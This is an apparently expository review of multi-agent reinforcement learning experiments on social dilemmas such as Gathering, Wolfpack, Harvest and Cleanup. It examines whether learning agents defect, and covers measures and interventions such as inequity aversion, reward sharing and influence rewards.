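In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back a fixed number of steps after a player takes it. A player can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. A hit doesn't directly change either player's score, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other player is gone.

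An episode lasted 1,000 steps. At each step a player moved in one of four directions, turned left or right, fired a beam, or stood still. It saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Each player had its own deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the share of random actions fell from 100 per cent to 10 per cent during training. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often players fired the beam while both were in the game.

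After 40 million training steps, agents fired their beams more often when apples grew back more slowly and when removed players stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

The incentives explain this pattern. Aiming takes time that a player could spend collecting apples. If apples are scarce, one player can pick nearly everything that grows, so removing a rival roughly doubles the attacker's collection rate until the rival returns. A longer removal extends this gain for the same effort. If apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, the attacker collects no more with the rival gone.

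To build the payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from versions with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from versions with scarce apples and long removals. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. Fear arises because two defectors keep tagging each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a cooperator facing a defector gets none. Some versions were not dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation did not yield more reward than mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear.

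The classification does not measure how much the pair loses by fighting. Apples return on a timer, so when one player can pick them all, a successful attack mostly moves apples from one player to the other. The pair loses only the apples that go unpicked while they aim or while both are out of the game. The agents may therefore have fought most in the versions where fighting least reduced the number of apples they collected as a pair.

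### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two players are wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf gets more when both are within the radius than a wolf gets for a lone capture, because in the game's story two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. Leibo and colleagues counted hunting alone as defection and measured it as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they never do.

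The wolves hunted together more when the team bonus was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Either they met first and then chased the prey together, or one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

Cooperators were trained in versions of Wolfpack with a large radius and bonus, and defectors in versions with a small radius and bonus. The resulting payoff matrices included Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Fear is easy to see in this game, because a wolf that waits for its partner may lose the prey to that partner. Greed is less obvious, because a joint capture gives each wolf a larger reward, but it plausibly comes from saving time. A wolf that goes straight for the prey loses no time waiting, and it still collects the team reward if a cooperative partner stays close.

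### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues then varied the agents instead of the games, changing the discount factor, the size of the neural network, and the number of recent steps stored for the network to learn from (100,000 or 1 million).

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
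| Larger store of experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

Patience favours attack in Gathering because the benefit of an attack comes later, but even patient agents stayed peaceful when apples were very plentiful. Leibo and colleagues do not explain why patience also reduced cooperation in Wolfpack. The result is puzzling because waiting for a partner means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which patient wolves should be readier to do. A reward 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 12 per cent at 0.9. Distant rewards may be harder to learn from, but the experiment did not test that.

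A larger store gives each agent more experience of the other's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this helps agents in Gathering dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it, and gives the wolves in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

They explain the effect of network size by suggesting that the harder skill needs a larger network. In Gathering that skill is attacking, and in Wolfpack it is hunting together, which depends on where the partner is. Extra capacity therefore helps the attacker in Gathering and the cooperator in Wolfpack. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add that agents with larger networks attacked more often in Gathering at every level of scarcity.

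This result is the paper's best argument for studying policies instead of single actions. Both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher looking only at the payoffs would expect a change in the learner to have the same effect in both. The result also counts against any general rule that more capable learners are either more or less selfish.

These experiments support the weakest of the three versions of the claim about defection, that reward-maximising learners sometimes defect on one another. They offer only limited evidence against the claim that such learners must defect, because peaceful agents are a counterexample only if their game is still a dilemma, and the motive to attack disappears in the versions with the most apples. The experiments also cannot show that learners defect by default, meaning most often. Leibo and colleagues chose ranges of scarcity and team bonus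 that produced results from peaceful to hostile, and the share of hostile results depends on where those ranges begin and end.

### Weaknesses in the design

Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by the conditions they were trained under, although the formal definition sorts them by behaviour. Policies trained in scarce and plentiful versions may differ in more than aggression. An agent trained with few apples has had more practice at finding them, so if it outscores a "cooperator" in a scarce version, part of the measured greed may be skill at collecting.

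Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, avoided this problem by training both kinds of policy in the same version of Gathering, where apples returned after 40 steps and removed players after 20. Defectors learned from their own reward alone, while cooperators learned from their own reward plus half of the other player's. The researchers also blended the two policies to make intermediate ones. Whatever policy the other player used, each player earned more by being less cooperative, but the pair earned more when both were more cooperative. This is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, found by a separate research group using a different learning algorithm. The labels therefore do not explain the dilemma in at least this version, though the result does not show how often dilemmas arise in other versions.

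Another weakness is that the payoff matrix mixes policies from different training runs, so many of the paired policies were not trained together. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of this by repeating the same training several times and swapping partners between runs. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which tagging the other player earns a point, agents with unfamiliar partners lost 34 per cent of their reward on the smallest map and 72 per cent on the largest. In a version of Gathering without tagging, they lost only 0.3 per cent. Agents evidently collect apples about as well with an unfamiliar partner, but they may not aim and dodge as well, so the payoff matrix entries that involve a defector are the least certain.

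Beam use is also an imperfect measure of selfishness. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes groups of five agents that cared about certain others in their network. Some of the most aggressive agents gave up some of their own reward to use the beam on those who depleted the resources of the agents they cared about. The 2017 agents had no such motive, because they learned only from their own apples and could not exhaust the supply, but counting how often they used the beam still doesn't distinguish attacks from self-defence.

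Frequent firing also doesn't prove that the agents' interests conflict. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote programs for a ten-player Gathering game. All ten players ran the same program, and the models were told to maximise the average reward, so no player had a separate interest. When average reward was the only feedback, the programs still included routines for chasing and shooting other players. When the models also received feedback on measures such as equality and peace, they could write programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. The instructions may have encouraged the shooting, since they described the other players as "rivals" and included a ready-made function for "exploitative" action.

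The agents' lack of memory limits the 2017 results more than any problem of measurement. Each network chose its action from the current view alone, so it kept no record of who had fired earlier. Even very patient agents therefore could not play strategies such as grim and Pavlov, which make cooperation depend on earlier moves. This may partly explain why greater patience led to more defection, whereas in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it helps sustain cooperation.

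The networks were also tiny. The default network has about 34,000 adjustable weights if every unit connects to every input. The published comparison covers only two network sizes, which is too few to extrapolate a trend from, and Leibo and colleagues don't report how many training runs they did for each setting.

Q-learning is a leading candidate model of how animals form habits, and Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation. In the DeepMind summary, however, they liken the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. The comparison with habit fits better, because independent learners cannot work out the long-run effect of a truce.

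### Later versions of the games

Nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of the 2017 experiments that varied scarcity, removal time and team bonus. Several later papers use the same names for different games, and the two described here do not test the original findings. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses "Gathering" for a game in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, which makes it a commons dilemma. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) uses "Wolfpack" for a game in which a capture takes at least two hunters, so a wolf can no longer defect by hunting alone.

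A grid-world Stag Hunt comes closer to testing the difficulty explanation. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) placed two independent learners on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Agents that reached the stag together earned 25 points each. An agent that reached it alone lost 1 point, and a plant was worth 2 points. All eight versions of the game had the same rewards. They differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and in whether the stag walked towards the nearest agent or wandered at random.

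Five pairs of agents trained in each version. In three versions, all with a stag that wandered at random, the agents settled almost entirely on plants, for a combined reward of about 4 points instead of the 50 available from hunting. In all four versions where the stag approached the agents, the pairs learned to hunt together at least some of the time.

Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the less risky equilibrium, but hunting carries little risk with these rewards. If the partner hunts with probability q, the expected reward is 25q − (1 − q) for hunting and 2 for foraging, so hunting is better whenever q is above about 12 per cent. In a plain matrix game with these payoffs, simple learners that start by choosing at random would move quickly to hunting. In the grid, the obstacle is probably the difficulty of learning to hunt together, since both agents must reach the same moving square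 together before either can discover the reward for cooperating. The foragers defected by the formal definition, but they may never have learned to hunt with a partner.

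## Cleanup and Harvest: larger groups, and whether their failure is defection

The foragers in that grid-world Stag Hunt counted as defectors, although they may never have learned the alternative. Experiments with larger groups raise the same doubt. When seven agents ruin a shared resource, the group's return is poor whether each agent gained by taking too much or none discovered how to preserve the resource. Most of the evidence comes from two games, Harvest and Cleanup, in which groups of independent learners usually do badly.

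### Social dilemmas with many players

Five players who each choose between two policies can produce 32 combinations, so a payoff matrix soon becomes unwieldy. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, and two curves, C and D, describe the game. When k of a player's co-players cooperate, the player earns C(k) by cooperating and D(k) by defecting. A graph of both curves is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who used such graphs in 1973.

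Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used the two curves to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to N players. The researcher still has to supply the cooperating and defecting policies. The game is a dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- C(N − 1) > D(0): when everyone cooperates, each player earns more than when everyone defects.
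- C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

With two players, these conditions reduce to R > P, R > S, and either P > S or T > R. The old requirement that 2R exceed T + S has no equivalent here, so a group may earn the most when some of its members defect.

An invented example shows how to read the curves. Five farmers share an irrigation channel, and each spends the day either mending it, which loses them 2 points, or working in their own field. Every farmer gets 2 points from the channel if nobody mends it, and 3, 4, 8, 9 or 10 points if one, two, three, four or five of them do. The jump from 4 to 8 occurs because it takes three people to fix the main leak.

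| Other farmers mending (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned by mending, C(k) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Earned by not mending, D(k) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Each farmer earns 8 if everyone mends and 2 if nobody does, while a farmer who mends alone earns 1. Fear appears on the left of the table, where a farmer with at most one helper loses a point by mending. Greed appears on the right, where three others have already fixed the leak and a farmer gains a point by staying away. In between, a farmer whose work would complete the repair earns 6 by joining and 4 by staying away.

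This game has two kinds of pure-strategy equilibrium, one in which nobody mends and one in which exactly three farmers do. If nobody is mending, a farmer who starts alone loses by it, and two who start together only break even. Selfish farmers could do much better than when nobody mends, but only if three of them start at once.

### The rules of the two games

Harvest is a commons dilemma. Players collect apples worth 1 point each, and an apple grows back only if others remain nearby. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used, the chance of regrowth at each step is 5 per cent with three or more apples within two squares, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. An apple therefore takes 20 steps on average to return in a healthy patch and 200 in a nearly bare one, and a bare patch stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. A player who takes the last apples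 gets all the points for them, but the whole group loses the regrowth, so cooperating means leaving apples on the ground.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma. Apples grow in a field, but waste collects in a separate river and slows their growth. No apples grow once waste covers 40 per cent of the river, and every episode begins just past that point. A player can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but cannot pick apples while at the river. If enough others clean, a player earns more by staying in the field. In both games, a player can also give up 1 point to fine another player 50.

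To draw the Schelling diagrams, Hughes and colleagues forced agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they created defectors by removing some agents' cleaning beam, and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage them to clean. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. The diagrams show that restraint and cleaning reduce an agent's own reward, but they can't show why an unrestricted learner ends up doing neither.

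### How independent learners fare

An earlier form of Harvest comes from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents were independent deep Q-networks of the same size as the default agents in Gathering. Instead of fining one another, they could fire a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Training on a large open map went through three phases:

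1. **Naivety**, up to about episode 900. The agents began by wandering at random, and apples stayed plentiful. They gradually learned to head for dense patches and stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit.
2. **Tragedy**, from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents had become such efficient pickers that the apples had no time to recover, and the supply was gone about halfway through an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
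3. **Maturity**, from about episode 1,500. The agents discovered that removing a rival from a scarce patch left more apples for themselves, and later they attacked even where apples were plentiful. The group's return recovered to slightly above its starting level.

The recovery came from agents attacking each other with the beam. At any moment some agents were out of the game, so fewer were picking and the apples lasted. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. Counting beam shots, which measured defection in Gathering, would therefore be misleading here, because attacks protected the resource.

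In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested sustainably there, while they usually exhausted the rest. When all twelve could fire, maps with walled regions produced more inequality than open ones, since an agent that learned early to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples. Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to compare agents that used the beam late in training with agents that did not. Agents that used it received more reward regardless of how many others did, but the group received the most reward when seven members did not use it.

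Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with a different algorithm, A3C, which learns a policy and an estimate of its expected return. Their unmodified agents, each trained on its own reward, failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either Harvest or Cleanup.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report more recent baselines in *SocialJax*, a fast software suite of nine games. They used PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in each update, to train agents on their own rewards and in groups that shared rewards to different degrees. In the table below, "half" means that a co-player's point counted half as much towards an agent's reward as its own, and "common reward" means that the two counted equally. The figures are mean returns.

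| Game | Agents | Own reward only | Quarter | Half | Three-quarters | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 7 | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two rooms | 7 | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |

Independent agents earned 60 per cent of what the best-performing groups earned in Coop Mining, where players can dig iron alone for 1 point or dig gold together for 8 points each. They earned 16 per cent on the open Harvest map and nothing in Cleanup. They never earned more than about 60 per cent in any of the nine games.

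The result is consistent, but it does not show how often such learners fail in general, because Guo and colleagues chose games that are dilemmas and set the growth rates of the two ores in Coop Mining to make it one. The figures also do not show whether the agents on the left of the table were following their interests or missing something that would have earned them more reward.

### Selfish choice or failure to learn

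A poor group result reflects selfish choice if each agent earns more from its harmful policy than it would by cooperating, given what the others do. It reflects a failure to learn if an agent could have earned more with a policy it never found. The idle farmers fall between these cases. They have a coordination problem, because none of them can gain by changing alone but three could gain by changing together.

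In Harvest, agents may fail because they never learn to connect picking an apple now with a bare patch much later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple that returns after 200 steps is worth only about 13 per cent as much as one picked now, and many other events in between obscure the connection. A researcher can test this explanation by leaving an agent alone with the resource, so that the delay remains but overpicking harms only that agent.

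Perolat and colleagues ran this test on a small map where a careless agent could strip every apple. Their single agent learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. Delay alone therefore does not prevent this kind of learner from harvesting sustainably, at least on a small map.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Richard Willis and colleagues trained a single PPO agent in Harvest and then added players one at a time, up to seven. Each agent had its own network and learned from its own reward. One agent alone collected more than any group. Groups of two to four still did well in all five runs, but with five to seven players the harvest collapsed.

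The incentive to over-harvest can grow with the size of the group. Suppose picking one apple too many gives the picker 1 point now but leaves the group with L fewer apples later, a loss shared equally among n players. Ignoring discounting, the picker gains whenever L/n is less than 1, so a loss large enough to deter a player in a group of four may not deter one in a group of seven. Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the incentive to over-harvest. Over-harvesting at first raised an agent's reward, but once the others did the same, all of them were worse off.

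Crowding is another possible cause, because seven agents can strip a patch faster than four even if their motives are the same. Willis and colleagues therefore kept the seven agents and the map, but made the agents share more and more of their rewards. The harvest recovered in all five runs. These agents had already learned to harvest sustainably. They stopped when restraint no longer increased their own reward, and started again when it did. This is good evidence that the collapse in Harvest is largely defection.

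Delay still makes the problem worse. Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion, a penalty for unequal rewards, improved results in both Cleanup and Harvest, but the benefit disappeared when they delayed the penalty. Agents in a group may therefore need quick feedback to learn restraint, even if a lone agent can learn it without that.

### Why groups in Cleanup earn nothing

Free-riding is a poor explanation for why some groups earn nothing in Cleanup. An agent free-rides when it picks apples while others clean, but these groups have no apples to pick, so a selfish agent would lose nothing by going to the river to clean.

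An agent that cleans alone might also gain nothing, because Guo and colleagues found that at least three agents have to clean before apples grow. Agents exploring at random would see no result until three of them happened to clean at the same time for many steps. They face the same problem as the farmers, but they also have to learn that cleaning makes apples grow.

Teaching the agents to clean first, then seeing whether they keep doing it, separates poor exploration from selfishness. Willis and colleagues started Cleanup with a single agent and slowed the pollution so that one cleaner could keep up with it. While choosing the training settings, they also capped the waste so that any cleaning would produce some apples. They then added more agents, and each agent still learned only from its own reward.

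The group's return rose steadily up to seven players. In one recording of these selfish agents, three of them cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned when waste had stopped new apples from growing. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of what the others picked.

Selfish agents therefore do clean when they know how, though later and less than would be best for the group. Untaught agents fail completely mainly because they don't learn to clean. Defection explains the smaller loss that comes from waiting until the apples run out before cleaning. Judging by the untaught agents' zero result alone would greatly overestimate how much of the loss came from selfishness.

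### When agents share a reward and still fail

Agents with a common reward have no private interests to pursue, so any failure among them must have another cause. Their results give a rough idea of how much failure remains without a conflict of interest.

In Guo and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, a group with a common reward earned 970, while a group that valued co-players' points half as much as their own earned 1,780. A likely reason the perfectly aligned agents did worse than the partly selfish ones is the "lazy agent" problem. If all seven agents receive the same reward, an agent that does nothing receives as much as one that works, and the learning algorithm has trouble telling which actions earned the reward. An agent can therefore end up idle even though it has no incentive to be. The size of the gap is uncertain because the results varied between runs, by 340 either side of the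 1,780.

In Harvest, coordination fails in a different way. Even with a fully shared reward, the seven agents that Willis and colleagues trained collected fewer apples than one agent working alone. All seven would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested. Their interests did not conflict, but agents learning separately had no easy way to arrive at this arrangement.

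A group trained on a shared reward is therefore a flawed baseline for measuring how much reward is lost to selfishness. Such a group may earn much less than it could, and comparing selfish agents with it would then understate the total loss. Changing the reward also changes how easily agents learn, so an improvement under a shared reward does not prove that the original agents were defecting.

### Measuring the conflict of interest

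Willis and colleagues proposed a measure called the self-interest level. Each agent keeps a share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among its co-players. The self-interest level is the largest share agents can keep while everyone still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. A high level means a little sharing is enough to resolve the dilemma. The lowest possible level is 1/n, at which all n agents receive the same reward.

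For the five farmers, the level is one half. The farmer who completes the repair gains even without the exchange. Any other farmer who starts mending loses 1 point overall, while each of the other four gains 1 point. After the exchange, this farmer loses s and receives a total of 1 − s from the others, for a net change of 1 − 2s. Mending therefore leaves the farmer better off whenever s is below one half.

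Nobody can solve Harvest or Cleanup this way, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They took agents that had learned to be selfish, lowered s in steps, and looked for the highest value at which the group did about as well as it ever would. They deliberately made the test hard by starting from selfish agents, because agents that leave a selfish equilibrium at some value of s would probably cooperate from other starting points too.

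| Game | Average group return just above the estimated level | Average group return at the estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 295 (s = 0.33) | 540 (s = 0.29) |
| Cleanup | 4,173 (s = 0.29) | 4,613 (s = 0.25) |

At these levels, an agent in Harvest values its own points two and a half times as much as a co-player's, and an agent in Cleanup values its own twice as much. Agents can therefore cooperate in these games while caring less about others than about themselves. The estimates come from five runs for each game, and the statistical cut-off was lenient. In Cleanup, for example, s = 0.29 only narrowly failed the test.

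The estimates also depend on where training starts. Willis and colleagues took seven agents that knew the game but had never met another player and trained them together. These agents still failed to cooperate without reward exchange. They did cooperate at a value of s slightly above the estimated level, though it took them longer, which suggests that preventing a selfish equilibrium is easier than getting agents out of one.

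The figures from Guo and colleagues agree only partly with these results. In Cleanup, their groups also did best when agents valued their own points twice as much as a co-player's. On the open Harvest map, however, that amount of sharing brought only 283 points, compared with 420 under a common reward. The two teams used different versions of Harvest and trained their agents differently, so the self-interest level may depend more on the whole experiment than on the game.

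Their Schelling diagrams for Harvest also differ. Willis and colleagues found that an agent always earned more by defecting, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Guo and colleagues found only fear, since an agent did better by cooperating if all the others did, as in Stag Hunt. Both teams took their cooperators from groups trained on shared rewards and their defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. The diagram therefore depends on what those particular agents learned, including how well they can pick apples.

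The difference between a "defector" and a cooperator can be one of degree. In Willis and colleagues' diagram for Cleanup, both usually cleaned the river, but cooperators started when pollution was lower.

### A dilemma that was not one

Externality Mushrooms looks like a clear test of selfishness. Five players eat mushrooms of four colours. A red mushroom gives its eater 1 point. A green one gives 2 points divided among all five players, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3 points divided among the other four, and an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

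PPO agents that trained as a group of five from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, and the group did poorly. When Willis and colleagues instead added players gradually, the agents learned to eat more green mushrooms, and each received more reward. Eating red had therefore been against the agents' own interest, although it resembled defection because red gave the eater the largest immediate reward. An agent that eats green makes more green mushrooms grow, and it receives a share of the reward when its co-players eat them. That share comes many steps later, and the agents trained in a full group never learned to expect it.

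Adding players gradually probably worked because it made the benefit of eating green mushrooms immediate at first. A lone player gets 2 points at once for a green mushroom, twice as much as for a red one. With two players, both colours give the eater the same reward, and red gives more immediately only with three or more players. By then the agents were already in the habit of eating green, and the delayed benefits were enough to sustain it.

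The game also fails Willis and colleagues' definition, which is stricter than the 2018 conditions. Their definition requires the group's total reward to rise whenever any agent switches from defecting to cooperating. In their Schelling diagram, the total was highest with one defector, and individual agents generally did better by cooperating. Sharing rewards did not help the group, as one would expect if no conflict of interest was holding it back, and its return fell slightly.

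In the Mushrooms game of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, reward sharing raised the return from 232 to 415. Their version has different growth rules and makes agents stand still while they digest, so it may be a genuine dilemma. But sharing could also help agents that only needed to learn what was good for them, because with a common reward an agent sees the full value of a green mushroom as soon as it eats one. Guo and colleagues did not add players gradually during training, and the returns alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

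### Tests with unfamiliar co-players

A group that does well in training may have learned to cooperate, or its members may only have adapted to one another. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, separates these cases by giving agents new partners. Each test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) combines a "substrate", the map and its rules, with a "background population" of agents trained separately for the test. The agents under test can practise on the map without limit, but they don't meet the background agents beforehand and cannot learn during the test. Their score is their own average return, excluding the background agents' returns.

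Some tests place a few background agents among a majority of the agents under test, and others do the reverse. In Cleanup, one kind of background agent cleans only if others are cleaning. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of a single agent. A group that relies on one full-time cleaner could do well in training and fail this test, because seven copies of an apple-picker would leave the river dirty. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which expanded the suite, justifies these tests by the risk that agents become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior" while researchers mistake this for progress.

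In the 2021 tests, Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms on 21 maps, once with individual rewards and once with rewards shared across the group. Groups trained on shared rewards did worse on average than those trained on individual rewards. In Stag Hunt, two of the three algorithms scored about the same in training under either scheme, but the versions with shared rewards scored close to random play when they played with unfamiliar agents. They had practised only with cooperators, so they had never learned how to respond to a defector.

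Cleanup was an exception, because only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than random. This fits the finding that selfish agents never learn to clean without being taught. Leibo and colleagues also trained selfish "exploiters" directly on each test, expecting them to achieve the highest possible scores, but other agents outscored them in Cleanup and the open version of Harvest. Training with the test's co-players was evidently not enough when several selfish agents had to cooperate with each other.

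These results complicate the idea that shared rewards produce cooperative agents. Agents trained on shared rewards usually benefit their partners, and the background agents did earn more on average when playing with them. But they cooperate unconditionally, so a selfish partner can exploit them. Neither kind of training reliably taught agents to reciprocate.

A later contest gave further evidence that a high score need not mean cooperation. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to estimate how likely each entry was to have certain abilities, such as reciprocity or following a convention. They inferred an ability from how well an entry scored in scenarios that call for it, and also estimated how well the entry did in scenarios that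 call for none of these abilities.

The top entries stood out mainly in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and on following conventions. The winning entry used rules its designers had written by hand for each map rather than a learned policy. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation did not matter.

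That conclusion is tentative because the contest's labels recorded only whether a scenario called for an ability, and some abilities came up in very few scenarios. Tešić and colleagues kept 7 of the 16 labels, after dropping duplicates and any that were not associated with lower scores. They also left several entries out of the ability profiles because the remaining labels predicted those entries' performance too poorly.

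## Interventions that turn defection into cooperation

Experiments that change one thing at a time can show why agents fail to cooperate, which a group's score cannot. If agents that defected begin to cooperate after a single change, their defection depended on whatever the experimenters changed. Researchers have altered the agents' rewards, the way they learn and the co-players they train with. Another option is to change the rules of the game by adding contracts or mediators. Agents can remain entirely selfish under a new learning rule or with new co-players, so those experiments bear most directly on whether reward-maximisers defect by default.

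### Penalties for unequal rewards

The inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents in 2018 comes from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from the quantity Uᵢ instead of its own reward rᵢ:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the β term penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues liken the two to envy and guilt.

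With two agents and the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the formula changes only the outcomes in which one exploits the other:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | −4α, 4 − 4β |
| **Row defects** | 4 − 4β, −4α | 1, 1 |

Greed falls from 1 to 1 − 4β. If β is above one quarter, greed disappears and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Fear rises from 1 to 1 + 4α, so envy on its own makes cooperation harder.

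Envy can help if agents can punish each other, as they can with the fines in Cleanup and Harvest. Suppose a cooperator has 0 points and an exploiter has 4. The cooperator gives up 1 point to fine the exploiter the usual 50, which leaves the cooperator with −1 and the exploiter with −46. At α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values with which Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results, the cooperator's U is −20 without the fine and −3.25 with it. The agent therefore learns to fine exploiters even though each fine lowers its own score.

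A β of 0.05 is too small to remove greed from the table above, but it has a larger effect in a grid world. Players there collect apples at different moments, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. One apple therefore counts against an agent at many steps. If the total kept 95 per cent of its value from each step to the next, an apple would add about 20 points to the agent's lead, summed over all steps. A β of 0.05 would then cancel the apple's whole value for an agent that stayed ahead of everyone else.

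The two penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, only guilt helped. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up consistently cleaning the river. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it produces apples for the others to eat. An envious agent can fine free-riders, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive to the free-rider.

In Harvest, guilt improved results slightly and envy improved them much more, even when only one agent in five had the envy term. Envious agents policed the others with fines, and a fine right after over-picking discourages the action that ruins the harvest. However, the group lost a large part of its apple income to these fines.

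The other four agents in that Harvest group are the most relevant to the claim about selfish learners, because they had no penalty term and learned only from their own points. They still picked sustainably once over-picking brought fines. Selfish agents have the same fining beam but don't use it for this purpose, probably because the agent that issues a fine loses points while the whole group benefits from the restraint.

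The penalties apparently work in large part by giving quick feedback, not only by weakening the incentive to defect. Delaying them leaves the total penalty for a given course of behaviour much the same, yet, as mentioned earlier, delayed penalties brought no benefit.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent an extra reward for changing what its co-players did, regardless of whether the change was fair or improved anyone's welfare.

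The influence reward is based on two sets of probabilities for a co-player's next action. One set is based on what the agent actually did, and the other is an average over everything it could have done. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For example, if a co-player turns left with probability 0.9 after the agent's actual move but 0.5 on average, the reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The reward is zero if the co-player ignores the agent.

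Groups containing agents with the influence reward collected more in both Cleanup and Harvest than groups of ordinary agents. In one Cleanup recording, the agent with this reward moved only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still, so a co-player could tell from its movements when there were apples outside the co-player's own field of view.

Jaques and colleagues also trained control agents that had no influence reward but could observe every other agent's actions, even at a distance. These agents did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with the influence reward, so some of the original failure came from missing information.

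Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the result may depend on the game and on the weight given to influence. The first version of their method gave influencers direct access to their co-players' policies, which rival companies would be unlikely to share. In a later version, each agent instead predicted what the others would do.

### Whether a changed reward refutes the claim

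Inequity-averse agents that cooperate are consistent with the claim that selfish learners defect, because they are no longer selfish. Hughes and colleagues showed this in a small test with two players in separate rooms. All the apples were in one room, and the agent there could press a button that sent the rest of them to the other player. Agents averse to having more than the other player pressed it even though this could only lower their own score, whereas ordinary agents never did. In a similar game, agents averse to having less destroyed a richer player's apples for no gain.

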